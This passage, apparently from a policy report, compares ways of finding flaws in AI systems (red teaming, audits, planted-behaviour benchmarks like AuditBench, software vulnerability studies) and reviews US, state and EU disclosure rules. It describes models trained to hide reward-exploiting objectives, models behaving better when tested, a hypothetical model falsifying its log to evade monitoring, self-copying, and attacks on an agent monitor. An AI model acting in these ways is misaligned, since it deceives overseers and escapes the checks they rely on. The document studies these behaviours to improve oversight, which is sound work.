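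Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could use details of how the company improves its models. But Anthropic, the company being assessed, chose what to remove, and readers cannot tell whether every redaction protected such details. Readers do know that evidence is missing, because METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left a smaller gap, because METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

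METR also published a companion review that came closer to an audit, because it compared a claim by Anthropic with the company's own threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Testing a model's answers would not have revealed this difference between the two versions. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

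METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standard for accountants.

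Some details of the assessment support this concern. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even so, it published a conclusion about the August threshold that was awkward for Anthropic. An auditor in Illinois will be in a stronger position in one respect, because the developer must by law provide the necessary materials.

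### Who does the work, and how

Discussions of outside testing often combine the question of whether testers are insiders or outsiders with the question of whether they act as adversaries. CISA's definition of AI red teaming, for example, requires the tester to be an outsider but doesn't require an attack. IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* calls all three activities in its title "external scrutiny" when outsiders do them. That label is useful for discussing access and independence, which all outsiders need, but it doesn't indicate what kind of flaw the work is likely to find.

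Both insiders and outsiders carry out adversarial tests and other kinds of assessment. Microsoft's red team consists mostly of employees who attack the company's products. METR also lists an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff had studied the acceleration of its research before METR's assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey about the use of models.

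| | Adversarial | Not adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own AI products | Anthropic monitors its own research for signs of acceleration |
| **Outsiders** | Employees of METR and Redwood Research attack OpenAI's system for monitoring agents | METR estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving |

The rows differ mainly in how much the work can reassure other people. Outsiders have less reason to protect a release date, but they usually know less about where to look. The columns differ in what the work can find. An attack can prove that someone could evade a monitoring system, while interviews and internal records can show how fast a company's research is moving.

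Developers can narrow the gap in knowledge without hiring outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, without holding shares in the company. Such evaluators still belong in the bottom row, but their position is less secure than their knowledge of the company might suggest, because Anthropic decides what they may see and publish.

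An audit can combine red teaming with other methods. If a developer claims that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of jailbreak, an auditor can read the developer's test records and also hire people to attack the safeguards, which would be red teaming. The auditor would then compare the attackers' results with the claim and decide whether it was true.

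## Whether different methods find the same flaws

People who want disclosure rules to cover more than red teaming assume that other methods find flaws red teams miss. The flattering GPT-4o update and the false police tip fit that assumption. But a few striking cases don't show how often this happens, and a red team told to look for flattery might have found it too. A better test is to run several methods on the same system and compare the flaws they find. NIST has run three kinds of test on the same AI applications, but it compared risk scores, not individual flaws. Other researchers have planted flaws in models to see which auditing tools find them. The most complete comparisons come from ordinary software, where researchers matched the flaws one by one.

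### NIST's pilot

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), for NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, describes three kinds of test: model testing to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to learn how people use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST gave the applications harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. A television assistant had to discuss a series without revealing spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating things that weren't true.

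In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script. The meal planner's script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one for a guest with coeliac disease and one that asked for the food "the more raw, the better". Red teamers were told to break the applications' guardrails, for example by getting the travel planner to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used the applications to plan a meal or a trip, or to read about a series, and chatted until they had what they needed.

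*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turned the results into risk scores from 0 to 10. The scores combine questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers with experts' annotations of 196 sessions. They cover only validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether an application does its job and does it consistently. NIST (2025) published scores for three applications, each on a different task.

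| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. NIST used the worst of the three scores as each application's overall score, so that a good result in one test couldn't hide a bad one in another. If NIST had only red-teamed the applications, the travel planner's overall score would have been the same, but the meal planner's would have been 3.39 instead of 6.30.

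These scores are weak evidence that the methods find different flaws, because they have no margins of error and the meal planner's high score comes from a very small sample. Greenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the high score. Users may have missed problems that experts noticed, the model may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. In the last case, model testing would have exaggerated the risk to ordinary users.

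The red-teaming scores also include complaints about things like unnatural dialogue, which have little to do with the testers' attacks. On the experts' ratings of guardrail violations alone, red teaming scored highest for two of the three applications, as would be expected if red teamers are good at breaking guardrails. For the television assistant, it scored 5.40, compared with 5.00 for model testing and 3.26 for field testing.

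Field testers and experts sometimes disagreed about the same kind of session. The television assistant's users gave it a risk score of 0, the lowest possible, for revealing spoilers, but 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. One explanation is that the assistant withheld harmless information, which NIST also counted as a guardrail violation. Another is that people who haven't watched a series can't always recognise a spoiler. NIST didn't publish a list matching individual flaws across the three kinds of test, so readers can't tell how many turned up in more than one.

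### Flaws planted on purpose

To work out what a method missed, researchers need to know what was there to find. They can plant a flaw and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose objective was to exploit errors in the way its training rewarded it. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four teams and one flaw can't show which methods work in general, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer.

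Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and used many more planted flaws. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour they made four versions of a model, 56 in all. They trained two versions on sample conversations that showed the behaviour and two on documents that described it. In each pair, they trained one version harder than the other not to confess.

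The agent could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. Some tools changed how the agent prompted the model, for instance by letting it write the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling). Others let it examine or alter the numbers inside the model. At the end the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

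With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many text fragments for the target to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that worked on the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. An automated auditor called Petri held its own conversations with each model and passed the most worrying ones to the agent. With Petri's help, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. A tool that breaks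 a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to eight, and an assisted form of prefilling raised it to 15. The agent almost never found another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, with chat or any internal tool. It found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models when it made them write the user's messages, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

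So a developer who relied on one of these tools would miss behaviours that another would reveal. However, the experiment doesn't compare red teaming with everything else. The agent was trying to identify a behaviour, not to cause a breach, so most of its work was closer to the technical investigations described earlier. Prefilling is also a common way to attack a model, and the researchers used it to try to extract confessions.

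The tools also had some failures in common. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent's average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Adding a method helps much less when a flaw is hard for every method to find.

Real flaws may be even harder to find than planted ones, because a behaviour planted by a short round of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that emerged gradually, as Sheshadri and colleagues note. But their agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

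### Comparisons in ordinary software

Security researchers have compared methods on programs that contain real flaws. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) tested three medical records systems. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, including Williams, 2022) repeated the comparison on a fourth, OpenMRS, which has almost four million lines of code.

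Both teams used the same four techniques. In exploratory manual attack, people try to break into the running program, following their own ideas and what they have learned so far. In systematic manual attack, they work through test cases written beforehand. In automated attack, software sends the program suspicious inputs. In static analysis, the only technique that involves no attack, software reads the source code without running it and looks for patterns that suggest a flaw. Exploratory attack is the closest to red teaming as defined earlier, because the tester is hostile and adapts.

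The table gives the results for OpenMRS. The hourly rates come from student teams who did the same assignments.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual attack | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual attack | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

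The researchers found 1,033 different flaws, but only about 30 of them with more than one technique. They found just one with all four, an error page that revealed details of the system. It was also the only flaw they found with both static analysis and any of the attacks.

Most of the flaws static analysis found were minor, so comparing the methods on severe flaws is fairer. Exploratory attack alone would have missed 164 of the 329 severe flaws, or half. All three kinds of attack together would still have missed about 43%, because they found almost none of the flaws that static analysis found. Static analysis alone would have missed 57%.

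These percentages depend on how the researchers judged severity. The static-analysis tools had rated another 233 flaws as highly severe, but the researchers considered the risk from each one low and downgraded them. Without that change, static analysis would have had 375 severe flaws instead of 142. Effort also differed between the methods, with 62 students contributing to the exploratory total and a small team of researchers producing the static-analysis results. With fewer students, exploratory attack would probably have found fewer flaws.

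Austin and colleagues had also concluded that the techniques found mostly different flaws, but their counts were very different. By Elder and colleagues' tally, the earlier study found 1,516 flaws with static analysis, 732 with automated attack, 136 with systematic attack and 13 with exploratory attack. Six people had spent 30 hours in total on exploratory attacks against one program, and one person had spent about 15 hours on each of the other programs.

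The two studies also differ on speed. Automated attack took the least time per flaw in the earlier study but had the lowest average rate in the later one. Part of the reason may be that Austin and colleagues counted only the time they spent reviewing possible flaws, not the time spent setting up the tools. They also seem to have counted each correct alert as a separate flaw. A manager choosing a method should therefore be wary of either ranking. The small overlap between the flaws that different methods find is better supported, since it appears in both studies despite their other differences.

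Different tools of the same kind can also find different flaws. Elder and colleagues used two static-analysis tools, which found 598 and 235 flaws, with only ten in common. One found 58 flaws that could let an attacker slip in commands disguised as data, and the other found none. If a developer discloses only that it used "static analysis", readers can therefore infer rather little about which flaws the analysis would have caught. The same may be true of "red teaming", because instructions for red teams vary so much.

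### Duplicates, false alarms and what only attackers find

Using more methods also produces more results that aren't new flaws. In the OpenMRS study, the automated attacks produced 787 correct alerts, but these pointed to only 23 flaws, or about 34 alerts per flaw. Someone had to read the alerts to identify the duplicates.

False alarms can be an even bigger burden. Of the 2,862 alerts from one of the automated attack tools, 2,597 were false, and a single rule that didn't suit the program produced nearly all of them. In the earlier study, 7,624 of the 9,140 alerts from static analysis were false. But the two static analysis tools that Elder and colleagues used raised only 20 false alarms in 962 alerts, perhaps because such tools had improved in the meantime.

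Judging the output of an AI system can be harder than checking an alert about code. When NIST's experts first assessed whether a guardrail had failed, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "can't tell" 111 times. Those assessments concerned spoilers and recipes, and trained annotators will probably be unsure about subtler harms too.

Extra evidence can make an investigator worse at finding flaws. In *AuditBench*, the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it had Petri's summaries. It questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of the runs in which it read the summaries, it went on to test ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation. The success rate was lower still, at 22.3%, with an internal tool meant to make models more honest. The tool often caused models to produce false confessions, and the agent investigated those instead of the real flaws.

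In other runs, the agent had good evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries directly described one model's steadily rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A developer can therefore have evidence of a flaw without recognizing it.

Attackers also find flaws that other methods miss. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws in OpenMRS, while static analysis found 24. In an injection flaw, the program treats an attacker's text as a command. The hidden instruction in the email assistant's inbox, described earlier, works in much the same way. Reading the code may show that a program accepts unchecked text, but making the program run a command proves that the weakness can be exploited. The six AI red-team exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed also suggest that attackers find flaws other methods miss, so the evidence for adding other methods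 is not a reason to drop red teaming.

Duplicate findings also have some value. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out how widespread they are in regular use. If both find the same failure, the developer learns that it is possible and that ordinary users run into it.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

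When the findings of two methods overlap only slightly, many more flaws may remain undiscovered. Testers can estimate the total number of flaws with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a pond. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. If a quarter do, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

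Here is an invented example. A red team finds 40 flaws in a model, and engineers who read its logs find 30. Ten flaws are on both lists, so the developer knows of 40 + 30 − 10 = 60. The engineers found ten of the red team's 40, which is a quarter. If they found a quarter of all the flaws, their 30 must be a quarter of the total, and the total is 120:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Sixty flaws would then remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough even if the method suits the case, because there are so few flaws in common. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 70 to 160 for the total number of flaws.

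The calculation assumes that a flaw on one list is as likely as any other flaw to be on the second. When the methods tend to find different flaws, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, 50 that mainly appear under attack and 50 that mainly appear in everyday use. The red team finds 35 of the first 50 and five of the others. The engineers find five of the first 50 and 25 of the others. The totals are still 40 and 30, but on average only six flaws will be on both lists. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 6 = 200, twice the true number.

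When both methods tend to find the same flaws, the estimate is too low. Suppose the model has 120 flaws, but neither the red team nor the engineers can detect 60 of them. Of the other 60, the red team finds 40 and the engineers find 30, with about 20 in common. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The developer already knows of 50 flaws, so it would conclude that ten remain, when the real number is 70.

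The formula fails badly on the OpenMRS figures. Exploratory attack found 185 flaws and static analysis found 823, with one in common. The estimate is therefore 185 × 823 / 1 = 152,255 flaws, or one for every 26 lines of code. The two static-analysis tools had ten flaws in common, which gives an estimate of about 14,000. Neither estimate is credible, because the tools detect different kinds of flaws and a difference of one or two shared flaws would change the result greatly. A small overlap is good evidence that each method finds flaws the other misses, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how many flaws are left.

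### How far the software results apply to AI

AI products contain a great deal of ordinary software. The bugs that made Claude worse in 2025, for example, were in the software and machinery that ran the model. The results from medical-records systems should apply fairly directly to this part of an AI product, but they may not apply as directly to the model itself.

Static analysis has no close equivalent for a language model. Programmers write source code in a language with known rules, so a tool can search it for known mistakes. Nobody writes a model's numerical settings by hand, and researchers can interpret only some of the patterns in them. This may be why reading the code found by far the most flaws in OpenMRS, while the tools that examined models' internals in *AuditBench* did worse than the best prompting tools. The software studies' rankings of techniques probably don't apply to language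 models.

Flaws in a model are also harder to count. A software flaw usually has a location, so two testers who point to the same lines of code have found the same flaw. But a flaw in a model is often a tendency. If a red teamer gets a model to praise a dangerous diet and a customer complains that it praised a hopeless business plan, they may have found one flaw or two. Splitting the tendency into many flaws makes the methods seem to overlap very little, while counting every case as "flattery" makes them seem redundant. Any study of overlap in AI would need to set its counting rules first, as Elder and colleagues did for software.

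Unlike OpenMRS, a model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, benchmarks and red teams could both miss the same flaw, so their agreement would not show that the flaw is absent. Records of real use and customer complaints are less affected by this problem because the model is doing real work. This is a good reason to expect them to reveal flaws that further testing before release would miss.

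How much customers and logs of real use add is still unknown, because NIST's field testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation and *AuditBench* used neither customers nor such logs. To measure this, a developer would have to collect every flaw found in one model by its red team, benchmarks, log reviewers and customers over the same period, then match the flaws under a single set of counting rules. Developers are best placed to do this because they hold most of the records.

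## What existing laws and proposals require developers to disclose

Developers hold most of these records, so officials have to request them to learn about flaws. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required the Department of Commerce to collect safety information from companies building the most powerful AI models. Among other things, the companies had to report how each finished model performed "in relevant AI red-team testing". That wording left unclear what a company should do about a serious flaw it found some other way.

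### The 2023 order and the proposed rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected a first round of information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register that would have made the reports routine. The rule would have applied to anyone in the US who was training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations or planned to do so within six months, and to owners of very large computing clusters. The Bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded these limits, and that the reports would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

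Each quarter, a company would have told the Bureau what it was training or planned to train. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days, and would have kept the answers confidential. The questions had to cover four topics:

- the company's training of models, and the security of that work
- who owned the models' weights (their numerical settings), and how the company protected them
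- the results of red-team testing, and what the company had done to improve them
- "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to risks that concerned national security.

The red-team topic was a method-based duty because it required the results of a named activity. Suppose an engineer reading log files notices that a model has copied itself to a server it wasn't meant to reach. The Bureau specifically mentioned self-replication as a danger when it explained the rule. If a red team had provoked the copying, the company would have had to report it as a red-team result. But a chance discovery in a log file isn't red teaming even on the wide reading of the US definition, so the company would have had to report it only under the general topic of safety and reliability, if at all.

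In its explanation, the Bureau asked for any potentially dangerous capabilities that developers had identified, which supports a broad view of that general topic. A company could have replied that the rule mentioned red-team tests because the Bureau wanted only those results. Since the four topics were only a minimum, the Bureau could have settled most such disputes through its questions, for example by asking companies to list every dangerous capability they had found by any method. If it had asked only about particular tests, it would have learned only about flaws that its own staff had thought of.

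The schedule was also slow for urgent discoveries. If a company found a flaw just after sending in its answers, it could have waited about three months, until the next round of questions, to report it.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out, so the red-team duty never became a permanent regulation. The comments on it still show how differently people understood what the government should ask for.

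### Two comments on the rule

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the proposal but asked for changes to the red-team topic. METR wanted the rule itself to mention the specific dangers that the Bureau named only in its explanation. It also pointed out a problem with asking what companies had done "to improve performance" on red-team tests: if a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested asking about improvements in safety instead.

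METR then listed 16 items that the Bureau could request when it asked companies about red-team results and related safety measures. Only three clearly involve attacks: the success rates of attempts to get harmful biological information out of a model, of similar attempts for cybersecurity, and of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Most of the others are benchmark scores, such as the share of 40 professional-level hacking challenges that a model solves. The list also includes uplift studies on biological weapons and cybersecurity, a checklist of security measures, and a survey of how much a company's staff expect AI progress to speed up in the next year.

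METR may not have regarded all of this as red teaming, since the security checklist, for instance, fits better among the connected safety measures. But its staff test models for dangerous capabilities, and when they considered what an answer to a question about red-team results should include, they chose mostly other kinds of evidence. A company that read "red teaming" narrowly could have left out most of that evidence.

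Such a list also goes out of date. METR expected new tests to supplement or replace the ones it named, so the Bureau would have had to keep revising its questions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed that companies report "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovering them. The institute is a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks. Its proposed duty was finding-based, so it would have applied whether a company discovered the behaviour through a red team, a benchmark or a log file.

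The institute's definition covered only dual-use capabilities, meaning ones with civilian uses as well as military or criminal ones, that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned work. Unexpected flattery or bias would not have counted. If the company had expected a dangerous capability, it could have waited until the quarterly report to disclose it.

The institute also wanted more detail about red-team exercises, including the raw data, anonymous profiles of the testers, and results that a company had set aside as anomalies. It gave the example of 100 biologists who get an average of 10% more help from a model than from other sources. Ten might get 20% more and another ten no extra help, and reporting only the average would hide the ten most worrying results. The institute also asked for a confidential way for employees to contact the Bureau directly, because employees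 are likely to see a dangerous capability first and may disagree with how their company describes it.

### Assessments and incidents in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which reflects later amendments, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315. The laws share most of their definitions, including the high threshold for "catastrophic risk" described earlier. Their main duties depend on the terms "assessment" and "incident", and none of them makes red teaming the trigger for disclosure.

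When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The laws don't define "assessment", so the word can cover a red-team exercise, a benchmark, an uplift study or a review of transcripts.

The developer has a lot of control over what it must disclose, because the report has to cover only assessments carried out under the developer's own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Suppose the framework requires a benchmark and a red-team exercise on biological weapons. The developer must summarize the results of both. Six months after release, an engineer reading transcripts discovers that the model has supplied a crucial step in making such a weapon, one that neither test covered. Unless the framework includes transcript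 reviews, the developer doesn't have to include the discovery in its report. Even if it does, the developer doesn't have to publish anything until it releases another model or substantially changes this one.

All three laws also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as described earlier for Illinois. The developer could break this rule if it knew about the discovery and kept telling the public that its model gave no real help with biological weapons. But the rule doesn't require the developer to announce the flaw.

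Large developers must send the state a second kind of summary, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. Officials could learn from these summaries about a model that the public has never seen. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Because the duty again covers "any assessment", a developer that made none would have nothing to summarise, although its framework must explain how it assesses this risk.

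The duty to report a "critical safety incident" applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The laws recognise four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

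Only the last of these can occur without harm, and it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose a developer's staff find that a model doing ordinary programming work has falsified its own activity log to avoid an alarm. The developer must report this if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same behaviour would not be an incident if a red team had built a test to see whether the model would falsify the log. The clause therefore leaves out results from deliberate tests of this kind, although the 2023 order asked for red-team results, and it covers chance discoveries, which the order left in doubt.

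The exception may exist because behaviour that testers worked hard to provoke might never appear in ordinary use, and because a developer might run fewer such tests if every success became an official incident. The result can still reach the public in the summary of assessments, but with less detail and no separate deadline.

The duty to report incidents therefore usually doesn't cover a serious flaw found in routine testing before it has hurt anybody. The flattering GPT-4o update and the three bugs that made Claude worse would not have come close to qualifying. Anthropic published the cases in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems, although even these probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold, and Anthropic didn't describe the model as deceiving its developer.

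### Deadlines, confidentiality and enforcement in the states

The main differences between the three laws concern timing and who receives the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it occurred |
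| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency-management agency and the attorney general |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

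The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a long delay before discovery doesn't break them. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, then nine days to tell the police. The tip would not have qualified as a critical safety incident under any of these laws. If it had, only the nine days would have counted, which would have met California's deadline but missed those in New York and Illinois.

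Incident reports are confidential too. The public will see only an annual summary that omits the developers' names, and California's first one is not due until January 2027. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the incidents reported.

California's legislators considered a broader duty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories of incident to cases that actually cause harm. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public, dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it.

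New York's law also became milder. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an original version with annual safety reviews and penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The amended text lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million, the same figures Illinois uses. In both states, the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents as required.

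New York's version could become broader again, because its new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. Officials could perhaps use this power to ask for serious flaws that have caused no harm, though a developer might argue in court that this went beyond what the legislature intended.

The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, but developers don't have to write a framework or hire an auditor until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is why other sources give different start dates. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, lists January 1, 2027, while the law firm Cooley gives January 1, 2028. The act sets no later date for incident reports, so that duty should begin in 2027. The published summaries of risk assessments will probably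 contain little before 2028, because they cover assessments made under the framework, which Illinois won't require until then.

In California and Illinois, information can also come from employees. Both states protect staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies however the danger was found, and whether or not the developer called it an assessment or an incident. But it doesn't require anyone to report.

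*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and notes that the state still has to decide, among other things, how to sort that information. Confidential reports can help only if officials have the staff and expertise to use them.

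The federal government may also override some state rules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) mentions an earlier order that directed agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and a March 2026 White House recommendation for a single national standard. All three state laws already let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has approved it.

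### Evaluations and incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing as part of a wider duty. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

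The main duty is therefore "evaluation", and a provider that did only red teaming or ran only benchmarks would not satisfy it. The provider must include the results in technical documentation and give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act does not require the provider to publish the results, and officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive.

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much broader than the American definitions, since one death or one serious breach of rights can be enough. But a flaw that hasn't led to any of these outcomes doesn't count, however dangerous it looks.

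The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter lists examples of evaluation methods:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and tests based on tasks
- red teaming and other adversarial testing
- studies of human uplift
- simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it
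- substitute tests for dangers that involve classified information.

The chapter also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Developers must also gather evidence without testing the model, for example by reviewing training data, studying past incidents or interviewing experts. After release, they must keep watching for problems. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties and log analysis that protects users' privacy. Together, these provisions cover almost every way of finding flaws described so far.

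A developer that has signed the chapter sends the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the developer describes its evaluations and their results, and explains why it considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for example after a material change in what the model can do, or after a serious incident or near miss.

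This is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring developers to disclose a serious flaw that has harmed nobody. If the engineer from the earlier example found the missing step towards a biological weapon in a transcript, and it undermined the case that the risk was acceptable, the developer would have to tell the AI Office. The duty would apply even though the engineer had found the flaw by reading. It would not cover a flaw unconnected with systemic risk, such as a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy.

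The public would learn less than the AI Office. The chapter requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and developers can remove sensitive details. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm.

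Providers must comply with Article 55, but signing the code is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way, and doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report in the code's form. The duties in Article 55 began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers of these models dates from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

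### Defences in Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas wrote laws that reward developers for finding their own violations. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. If the attorney general sued, a developer could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation and was following a recognised risk management framework. It had to have found the violation through feedback it had encouraged users or customers to give, through adversarial testing or red teaming as NIST uses those terms, or through an internal review.

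"Internal review" is broad enough to cover most benchmarks, data inspection and transcript reading. A developer that learned of a problem from a newspaper would have had more trouble using the defence, because it had not asked for that feedback. The list therefore gave developers a reason to look for violations themselves and to ask users about them.

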